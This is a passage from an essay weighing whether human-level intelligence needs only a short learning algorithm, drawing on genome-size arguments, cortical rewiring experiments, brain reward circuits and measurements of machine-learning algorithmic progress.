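These results make it more plausible that compact rules can specify a working circuit, but the human case is much harder. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the cortex would need to be compressed 100,000-fold to a million-fold. The networks in the experiments also probably had many more weights than they needed. Other researchers have removed 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which would account for a factor of ten of the compression.

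A more important limitation is that the small networks stored a particular skill. The compressed photograph network started with a higher score, but then learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. Compressed weights from digit recognition even slowed down learning to recognise clothes. Transfer from photographs to house numbers went better, and the compressed weights helped as much as a full copy of the original ones, with 92 times fewer parameters. Compressing the rules by which a network learns would be more relevant to whether the learning algorithm is simple. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) takes that approach.

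The training method also differed from evolution. It used gradient descent and copied what the large network had learned back into its "genome", whereas animals don't pass on learned wiring in their DNA. The experiments show that compact rules exist for these tasks, but not how evolution would find them.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) adds newer evidence about reuse. The researchers trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on a short memory task, then added copies of it for longer and longer versions. A small network with three layers of 16 neurons generated the connections from each copy to the next. With 80 neurons per module, each link has 6,400 weights, so training every link directly takes a lot of computation. The small network's size hardly grew as the chain got longer, and the networks it wired withstood random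 damage better when the modules were small. However, the researchers tested only two artificial memory tasks, and they still trained each module's output connections in the ordinary way.

### Testing the genome argument

The genome argument supports the claim that at most about 750 megabytes of inherited instructions are enough to produce human intelligence, given a human egg cell, a womb and an ordinary human childhood. Most objections are about what the cell and the childhood contribute, or about how little we learn from an upper bound.

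The biologist PZ Myers disputes the argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He says that development adds information at every step, so the size of the genome doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He compares Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that operating systems and games need no more information than that.

Some of the information that development adds is random. Myers points out that no two pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, are exactly alike, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. A program can get such variety from a random number generator. The rest of the information has to come from the genome, the cell or the surroundings. In terms of description length, the cell is the computer that runs the genome's program. The genome encodes most of the cell's machinery, and very similar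 machinery builds livers and mice, so the cell probably contributes little information specific to human intelligence.

But an interpreter that lets an ordinary computer run the same program might be very long, and it would certainly be slow. Running the genome itself would require simulating the chemistry of billions of growing cells, which is far beyond any existing machine. A programmer could instead write code for what the chemistry accomplishes, but nobody knows how many lines that would take. Like AIXI, the genome argument therefore sets no limit on running time. Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection, since simple decoding was enough for their small networks.

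Myers's example of the operating system is a stronger objection to the childhood condition. Just as a chip doesn't contain its software, a newborn doesn't have the language, arithmetic and general knowledge that an adult has picked up from other people. But a learning algorithm would acquire these from training data, so the objection refutes only the claim that 750 megabytes describe an adult mind, not the claim that they describe a learner.

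Teaching is harder to classify. Turing assumed educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a child. If a machine needed specially designed lessons, they would count toward the algorithm's length, as purpose-built training environments do. But children learn to speak and find their way around without formal lessons, so I doubt deliberate teaching accounts for most of their general ability.

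Another objection is that much of the genome may have nothing to do with intelligence. That would lower the limit, which helps the case for simplicity, but it also means we can't infer much about the actual limit from the genome's total size. In an extreme example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 200 million bits, yet Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons would take only about 90,000 bits. Kurzweil and Nielsen also arbitrarily assign half of their totals to the brain, even though many genes affect both the brain and other organs.

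An engineer might need even less information than the brain's share of the genome contains. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives the hypothetical example of a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer could replace with one line of code for a sine wave. The essay assumes that people could understand the brain's learning algorithm but haven't discovered it yet. The genome calculation wouldn't help researchers much in finding it, since there are 2<sup>16,000,000</sup> different strings of 16 million bits and the calculation doesn't narrow down which ones to try.

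The most damaging objection to the simplicity claim is that even a few megabytes can hold a lot of complicated machinery. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes could hold 625 ingredients of a thousand lines each, about a hundred times the half-dozen the claim allows. The genome also has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes (*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, 2024). Yudkowsky guessed that the brain's design involves about 1,000 deep mathematical insights, though he thought it simpler than Windows.

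Zador argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome and is not the result of clever learning algorithms. If he is right, the brain's share of the genome could consist largely of separate instincts and specialised wiring. Someone who expects a simple algorithm can reply that an AI doesn't need most of those, and that the rest may be a few rules used over and over. We can't tell which view is right from the size of the genome, so the evidence has to come from the brain itself, especially from how similar its regions are.

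## Whether the brain learns with one algorithm or many

The missing part of AI may well be short to describe if a single learning rule accounts for most of what a human brain can do, but probably not if seeing, speaking and planning each depend on their own learning mechanism. Most of the debate is about the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, where perception, language and deliberate thought largely take place.

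### The repeating circuit

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. Nearly every part has about six layers, with similar kinds of cells and connections. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, counts about 100 million repeating units in the cortex. If the units are copies, the genome needs to describe only one, plus rules for arranging the rest.

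Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay from the early years of deep learning, proposes a strong hypothesis that people are born with the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and learn everything else. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold nearly the opposite view, that the mind consists of many evolved programs, each for a particular problem such as recognising faces or choosing a mate.

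Similar anatomy is weak evidence for a common algorithm, because two circuits that look alike could change their connections by different rules. Experiments that give a brain region input it does not normally receive are more informative.

### The rewired ferrets

In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two experiments that defenders of a single algorithm often cite. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate relays in the thalamus. The researchers cut the auditory relay off from its usual input and removed the superior colliculus, where some nerve fibres from the eyes normally end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory relay. The relay was still connected to the auditory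 cortex, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes.

Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed four of them striped patterns at different angles and imaged their auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond most strongly to the same angle, and patches for different angles meet around points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex also had patches and pinwheels, and its cells were about as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex. Its map was cruder, with larger, less regular patches and 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The sideways connections within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one point marked about 12 clusters of connected cells, the same as in visual cortex, compared with 4 in ordinary auditory cortex.

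In the second experiment, Sur's group tested whether the ferrets could use these signals by training them to respond differently to lights and sounds. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that the ferrets still recognised a light as a light after the researchers had destroyed the normal visual relay. They could also distinguish finer stripes from coarser ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting lights they had seen through the rewired pathway, but could still detect sounds.

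These tests covered only gross aspects of vision, as Nielsen remarks in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts a similar criticism, that the ferrets had not acquired normal vision by another route because their discrimination was weaker. But their poor vision isn't strong evidence against a common algorithm, since the surgery may have caused it. Most of the fibres that reached the auditory relay came from a different class of eye cell than the fibres that supply the visual cortex.

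A bigger problem comes from a point Cannell makes in favour of the single algorithm, which is that many different learning algorithms produce cortex-like features when trained on suitable sensory data. If so, angle-selective cells could have appeared in the auditory cortex even if it learns by a different rule from the visual cortex.

Makin and Krakauer think the auditory cortex in this experiment applied a generic operation to a new input and did not acquire the abilities of a visual area, since an animal can notice a light without any angle-selective cells. They add that the two regions already had the same basic circuit, in which input arrives at a middle layer, recurrent connections amplify it, and neighbouring cells inhibit one another. This is a good objection to the popular story that a hearing region learned to see, but a generic operation shared by hearing and vision is more or less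 what the single-algorithm view predicts. The critique is a stronger objection to extending the result to the rest of the cortex. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows what would have happened if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and lacks the features that the sensory areas share.

Sur himself cautioned in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that experience does not "write on a blank slate", and that the rewired region was less gracefully organised than a visual one.

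### Visual cortex in blind people

People who are blind from birth provide a test without surgery. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* notes that this activity increases with the complexity of the language. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made reading Braille. If cortex that normally handles vision can learn to handle grammar, that is strong evidence for a general learner.

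Makin and Krakauer doubt that it can. The pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the brain's touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. The effects also spread to other parts of the brain. *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations* adds that activity alone doesn't reveal what information a region represents.

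Much of the takeover is also less radical than it first appeared. Most of it occurs in higher visual areas, many of which respond to touch or sound in sighted people too, and these areas tend to keep their usual functions. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an area that responds to visible motion in sighted people and to heard or felt motion in blind people. Areas for faces, tools and scenes follow a similar pattern.

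Language doesn't fit this pattern so easily. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* reports that in infants, as in blind adults, activity in the visual areas is more closely linked to the prefrontal cortex than to the areas for other senses and movement. Language may therefore take over visual areas in blind people by using connections that already exist in infancy. Those connections explain how the signals reach the visual areas, but these areas still have to learn to process them.

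Other cases show that regions of the cortex are not interchangeable:

- Some children with dense cataracts from birth have surgery as late as the age of 12. They can see some things immediately and are susceptible to standard optical illusions, so other senses can't have completely taken over their visual cortex.
- In deaf cats, cooling an auditory area that normally locates sounds also impairs their ability to locate things by sight. But cooling a normal visual area abolishes that ability in deaf and hearing cats alike, so the auditory cortex doesn't replace the early stages of vision.
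- Most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. If every part of the cortex could learn every job, healthy tissue should be able to compensate. Language sometimes recovers well, but it moves to the matching areas in the right half of the brain, which already process some language in most people.

Makin and Krakauer use these cases to argue that the cortex cannot take on unrelated functions, even early in development. They make a good case against the idea that any patch of cortex can learn anything, but not against a common learning algorithm. Two copies of the same neural-network program would also be poor substitutes for each other if their inputs and starting weights differed.

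### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has discovered yet and which large language models lack. He offers the human brain as proof that it exists. His argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

1. *The cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections, and it is the main source of human intelligence.* The ferrets give some support to a common algorithm for the sensory areas. "Random" is probably too strong. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, write that the visual cortex has edge detectors and the auditory cortex has maps of pitch before an animal learns any specific task.
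2. *The algorithm for the whole brain fits in the genome.* This is true, but the genome is large enough for hundreds of complicated mechanisms.
3. *Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.* This suggests that the last step to human intelligence was fairly small, but not that the brain both species inherited was simple.
4. *One brain design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.* This is the strongest premise. Evolution can't have supplied a module for rocket design, so people must have learned it with more general machinery. Byrnes also points out that someone who wants to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, and nobody has to redesign the person's brain first.

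The fourth premise shows that the machinery is general, but a general learner could still need a long program. Byrnes says that dozens of theories disagree about what the six layers of the cortex do, and that simulations based on them are unimpressive toys. He takes this as a sign that important insights about learning remain undiscovered, but one would also expect it if the cortex were very complicated.

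Even if the brain's learning algorithm has a simple core, a language model might acquire the same abilities by a different method. Byrnes believes that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, but he says that he isn't arguing for that belief in the essay.

### The case for many mechanisms

The classic version of this view is Minsky's "Society of Mind", which he developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Each of the small processes in his theory is simple, but they differ so much that a full description would be long. Many of the brain regions he cited as evidence lie outside the cortex, so Minsky could be right about the brain as a whole while Byrnes is right about the cortex.

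Regions within the cortex differ as well. Makin and Krakauer list differences in molecules, cell arrangement and wiring. Particular functions also tend to occupy the same places in everyone, which Cannell concedes seems to favour evolved modules. Nielsen mentions evidence from evolutionary psychology that people in all cultures have music, dance, pronouns and verbs. But the fixed locations may have a simpler explanation. Fibres from the eyes reach the same part of the cortex in everyone, so even a completely general learner would develop vision there.

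The structure present at birth is harder to explain by learning. The cortex's map of the body is largely settled by then, although the womb offers little variety of experience. Fish develop working visual circuits even when researchers suppress their neural activity. When researchers gave cochlear implants to adult cats that had been deaf from birth, one of the cats' higher auditory areas responded to the implant much as it does in hearing cats. Genes must therefore specify a good deal of the starting structure.

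This adds little to the length of the algorithm if regions differ only in their settings, but it could add far more if they differ in their learning rules. Suppose the cortex had 200 areas that all used one rule, and each needed 50 numbers to specify its mix of cells, its starting connections and so on. At 16 bits per number, the settings would take up 160,000 bits, or one per cent of the 16 million bits allowed for a simple algorithm. If each area instead needed its own rule of a thousand lines, the rules would take up 200,000 lines, four times the limit.

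In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen's group, which reported that an outsized share of the cell types in a mouse's brain is found in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. These are older structures beneath the cortex that control such things as hunger, temperature and reflexes. The finding suggests that much of the brain's inherited complexity lies outside the cortex, though the number of cell types is only a rough guide to the complexity of an algorithm. The count also doesn't show whether different areas of the cortex learn by the same rule.

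### A simple learner with complicated rewards

Marblestone and Byrnes combine the two views. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed. It produces innate reflexes, as well as the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

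Even the learning subsystem probably uses more than one algorithm. Zador and colleagues explain that the hippocampus can store an episode after one or a few exposures, while the cortex slowly extracts regularities from many. The cerebellum adjusts reflexes, for example over the hours or days after someone gets new glasses. The strictest single-algorithm view is therefore unlikely, but a simple algorithm is allowed half a dozen ingredients, so three or four learning rules would still qualify.

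In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), Marblestone told Patel that AI researchers have neglected the objectives that systems learn to meet, and that they favor mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution gave different parts of the brain many different objectives, which become active at different stages of development. When Patel asked whether the cortex has a universal learning algorithm, Marblestone said, "we don't know". One possibility he likes is that every area of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model predicts only what comes next.

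Survival and reproduction come too late to serve as rewards, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Animals therefore get intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and exploration. Marblestone uses these rewards to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure.

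Innate signals can also provide a curriculum. Marblestone cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant innately notices when one object makes another move. The object that causes the motion is often a hand, so the infant soon has many examples of hands. Together with an innate face detector, this lets the infant work out where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. Following people's gaze then helps the infant imitate them. A few short rules thus let the infant learn what might otherwise require a large collection of labelled pictures.

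### How a reward could attach to a learned concept

The genome can't contain a reward for impressing a famous scientist, because the concept of a scientist exists only in a brain that has learned it. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explained them to Patel with the example of a spider, which works roughly like this:

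1. The superior colliculus, which has its own simple form of vision, detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. Cells in the hypothalamus trigger a flinch and a negative reward. None of this requires learning.
2. Meanwhile, the cortex learns about the world. Some of its cells come to respond to spiders, including pictures of them and the word "spider". The genome doesn't specify which cells these will be.
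3. A Thought Assessor, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from many cells in the cortex and tries to predict flinches a moment in advance. Suppose a child flinches in 10 of 1,000 moments, and the spider cells are active just before 8 of those flinches and on 2 other occasions. A flinch then follows spider activity 80 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time otherwise. The Thought Assessor strengthens its connections from the spider cells and weakens those from cells that don't help.
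4. Years later, someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The superior colliculus detects nothing, but the word activates the spider cells, the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, and the steering subsystem responds with fear.
5. That response is itself a training signal. The person may learn to avoid the shed where it happened.

Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for everything from laughing to tasting salt. They could all use the same learning rule, but each needs its own innate signal to predict.

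Evidence supports some parts of this theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre in the brain. Young songbirds get dopamine signals that depend on how closely a note matches their tutor's song, and the same circuits suppress these error signals when the birds sing to a potential mate. These findings make it likely that animals learn from many specialised signals, but they don't show that shame or admiration works this way in people. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated.

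### What an engineer would have to build

Byrnes guesses that the brain's reward circuits would take tens of thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal description of a program) to describe. He places himself between Cannell, who expects much simpler circuits, and the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who expects much more complicated ones.

Hand-written rewards count towards the 50,000-line limit for a simple algorithm. A reward system of 20,000 lines would leave 30,000 for the learner, but one of 60,000 lines would exceed the limit by itself. Even 20,000 lines would be too many if the whole algorithm is supposed to consist of half a dozen ingredients of about a thousand lines each.

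An AI doesn't need to crave salt or flinch at insects, though, so an engineer could leave out many of these rewards. If curiosity and attention to other people were enough, the remaining rewards might take only a few hundred lines of code. But Marblestone suspects that specialised objectives help explain how people learn so much from so little data. If he is right, leaving most of them out would make the system learn more slowly.

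| Position | What an engineer would have to supply | A finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | One learning rule, a rough layout and a few simple rewards | Prefrontal cortex develops working vision when it receives signals from the eyes early in life |
| Many mechanisms | A separate mechanism for each major ability, and ways to connect them | Areas of the cortex change their connections by rules that no common formula can describe |
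| A simple learner with complicated rewards | A few learning rules and perhaps tens of thousands of lines of rewards and curriculum | Disabling one steering circuit at birth prevents an animal from learning one kind of skill but leaves its other learning intact |

The third position fits the current evidence best. It can account for the similar structure across the cortex, the variety of cell types beneath it and the different instincts of related species. But it is the most flexible of the three, since its defenders can explain almost any innate behaviour by adding another reward.

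Detailed brain maps should help test it. Marblestone wants large mapping projects and comparisons between the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Researchers already have a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Zador and colleagues expect a coarse model of the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, to be feasible within five years. But they warn that a wiring diagram doesn't produce behaviour by itself and wouldn't directly reveal how connections change with experience.

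AI researchers could test the same idea without waiting for the maps. They could train two copies of one learner in the same simulated world, one with a single simple reward and the other with a rich set of innate rewards and a curriculum, then compare how much experience each needs to master tasks that neither set of rewards covers. If the second copy needed much less, that would suggest that engineers need to write much of the steering subsystem.

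## How complicated past advances in machine learning were

Nobody can read the brain's learning algorithm yet, but most advances in machine learning are public, so anyone can check how long a description each one needs and how much it achieved. If past advances needed only short descriptions, the next may well too, provided the remaining gaps resemble those researchers have already closed.

### Content or architecture

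*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a dispute the two had mostly in late 2008 about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Much of the dispute was about what makes a mind capable.

The economist Robin Hanson thought general intelligence mainly requires a large stock of accumulated knowledge. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson also expected progress to come in small steps, since most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse, video conferencing and email in 1968 but never became radically more productive by using its own tools. In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities, which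 work well because people got lots of details right.

Yudkowsky thought people underestimate the brain's algorithms because they can't introspect on them. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like ours, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He compared entering facts by hand, without the algorithms to use them, to playing back human words on a tape recorder.

Hanson expected machines to use Cyc well before they could learn from ordinary writing. The reverse happened, which supports Yudkowsky's side. But in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post, Hanson also predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from vast content and computing power, and that architecture would add little. Large language models do rely on vast amounts of both, though how much their architecture contributed is still disputed. AI Impacts, a research group that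 summarised Hanson's views, reports that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his mind about intelligence.

### Four advances

**Backpropagation.** To train a network, a developer has to know, for every weight, whether raising it would raise or lower the penalty. The crude method is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion reruns for a single adjustment. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, gets all the answers from one pass forward and one pass back. If layer *l* turns the previous layer's output *h*<sub>*l*−1</sub> into *h<sub>l</sub>* using weights *w<sub>l</sub>*, and *L* is the penalty, the chain rule of calculus gives

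$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_l}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_l}\,\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial w_l},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l-1}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_l}\,\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

The first equation specifies how to change the weights of layer *l*, and the second gives the number used to do the same for the layer before it. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as three forward passes, which made it practical to train networks with many layers. The code takes a few dozen lines in a file like Karpathy's.

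**The transformer.** The leading language models before 2017 were mostly LSTMs, networks that read one token at a time and squeeze everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. In a transformer, each position looks directly at the earlier ones. Position *i* has a query *q<sub>i</sub>*, a key *k<sub>i</sub>* and a value *v<sub>i</sub>*, which are lists of *d* numbers computed from its token and context. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

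$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

The transformer uses a step called attention, which takes about ten lines of code. In the sentence "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", attention can put most of the weight for "it" on "trophy". During training, no position in the text has to wait for another to finish, so thousands of processors can work on a text at once. Most of the other parts of the transformer already existed.

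**Chain-of-thought reasoning.** A transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the product of 23 and 47 immediately, all the work must fit within that bound. If it first writes that 23 × 40 is 920 and 23 × 7 is 161, each step is easy and the results stay in its context for the final addition. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models do this, which greatly improved their answers to multi-step problems. This required no new code or changes to the weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that the method takes a lot of computation and that the generated reasoning may be wrong.

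**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass the check. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. A common version of the method compares each reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the average *r̄* and changes the weights *w* in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(\text{attempt}_i)$$

The two correct attempts get a factor of 0.75 and become more likely, while the six wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. The core of this method also takes a few dozen lines of code on top of an ordinary training program. The method led to models that reason at length before they answer. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics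 tests as they would have from ten times the training computation.

The method is short, but it needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and producing one took earlier advances. If a model succeeds in one attempt in a million, eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems will almost certainly produce no success to reinforce. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, says reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

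All four are far below the thousand-line limit for a simple ingredient. It is less clear whether they also worked without retuning everything else. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent on large batches of text. Much of the transformer's success may therefore have depended on Adam, a better update rule from 2014, although another group has since found settings that make the gap between plain gradient descent and Adam very small.

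These four are lumpy innovations of the kind Hanson said could change his mind. But they are also among the best-known advances in the field, and an idea that fits on one page is more likely to become well known, so a fair count has to include obscure advances too.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) and found the same sequence in each. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then a more general method, based on search or learning, overtook these programs when computers became fast enough. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. In other words, he expects trained models to be complicated but thinks the learning algorithm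 shouldn't be.

Scott Alexander's essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) connects this with a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." As far as Alexander knows, OpenAI used no insights from linguistics to build models that write fluently.

One reply is that researchers still choose the architecture and the data, and that more computation helps only if they choose well. Sutton's lesson alone gives no reason to prefer a transformer to an LSTM, since both are general methods that learn from data. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 computing budgets, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation to match a transformer.

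Marcus replies differently, arguing that successful systems have more built into them than their makers admit. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its designers gave it the rules of each game, a method of searching through possible moves, and a type of network that suits patterns on a grid.

Marcus is right that AlphaZero didn't start from nothing, and his example is a good argument against a blank slate. But it is a weak argument against a short algorithm, because the rules of Go and a basic tree search together take a few hundred lines of code, and the same search works for Go, chess and shogi. In the 2008 dispute, Sutton's lesson supports Hanson's view that computing power is important, but counts against his hopes for hand-entered knowledge.

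### Which changes produced the gains

Researchers usually measure an improvement by the computation it saves. A method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computation is a tenfold gain. A study by Epoch AI estimated that the total gain in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, later tried to find out which changes produced it.

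They worked in three steps:

1. They took a small modern transformer, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two.
2. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, from about 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 29 million. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. An early transformer without the later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.
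3. They extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and added calculations and published estimates for changes they hadn't tested.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
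| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow together. Until then, developers had followed a 2020 rule that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The correction needed essentially no new code, only different numbers in the plan for a training run.

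These figures support Yudkowsky's view more than Hanson's, since one architectural change accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. They also undermine a common argument for many small insights, that steady progress requires a steady supply of ideas. Suppose a change cuts the computation needed by a factor of ten today, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. After six such increases, it saves a factor of 640 without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example of how the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Recent transformers with a mixture-of-experts design appear to gain about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but only show a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers.

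The main weakness of the 352-fold figure is that it extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude, since the largest LSTM run used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI. A small error in the slope would change the figure a lot, and few people have looked for the best way to train a large LSTM. The count also leaves a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained, though data improvements, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, could explain much of it. The count stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

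### How much came from better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly tested the effect of newer data. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

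Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so this doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Both results would follow from one large change of architecture and then several years in which data improved faster than methods. The 12-fold and 3.7-fold savings also overlap. If they were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data gained only 1.57-fold a year over the 2019 pair, or 15-fold in six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among small-scale improvements, which should have saved a factor of 21.7 together but saved only 7.9. Multiplying the claimed benefits of many refinements therefore overstates their combined effect.

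Hanson could fairly cite this result as evidence that content matters. But nobody wrote the better data by hand to train models. The newest dataset is mostly text selected from web pages, partly by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. Such a program can be short, although finding a good one takes many trials.

Patel and Han warn that their experiment probably undervalues the recipes. Much of the research on models has gone into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and small runs can't measure the benefit of that work. They also suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

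Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), comes to a similar view. He credits the transformer and the 2022 correction with gains, and attributes less than a tenfold gain to all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018. His example is Karpathy's program nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but so would many other combinations. He presents the split as a plausibility check and says he has no experience of training language models.

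### Why the annual estimates differ so much

Forecasters more often quote a single annual rate of progress. The rates differ partly because the studies measure different things. For example, *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given level.

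| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Computation for pre-training | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Epoch AI's 2025 study | Computation for training, mostly pre-training | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least computation needed to catch up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected methods, against an LSTM, at growing budgets | 2.1-fold |
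| Patel and Han | Small models with 2019 and 2025 recipes and data | 1.57-fold |

A reader commenting on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* objects that MIRI's high figure depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation, so later models could easily be more efficient.

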